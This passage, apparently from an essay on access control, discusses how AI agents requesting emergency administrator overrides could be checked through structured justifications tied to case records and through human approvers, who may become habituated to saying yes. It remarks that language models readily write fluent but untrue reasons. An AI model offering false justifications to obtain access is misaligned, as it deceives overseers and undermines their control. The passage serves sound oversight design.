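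An agent's written reasons may also be less informative than a person's. A reviewer in Buenos Aires could see at once that a string of random letters wasn't a reason, but a language model would nearly always write a fluent one, whether or not it was true. Google uses a partial remedy that Barrett and colleagues call structured justification. When support staff open a customer's payment details, they cite the customer's case number, and software can check that the details belong to that customer. An agent could be required to do the same, and the check wouldn't depend on how convincing its explanation was. This would work only for emergencies that already have a record, such as an open incident report.

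A company could instead let only people use the override, and have the agent ask one of them when its own tools aren't enough. The approver would need to understand the request and feel able to refuse it. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may not want to reject a manager's request, and that an approval system has little value if people can't say no. An agent has no seniority, but people who supervise agents get used to approving their requests. Barrett and colleagues also write that a reviewer can approve a small tool's action much more confidently, because it is clear what the tool will do. For example, a request to restart one service is easier to judge than a request for an hour of administrator access.
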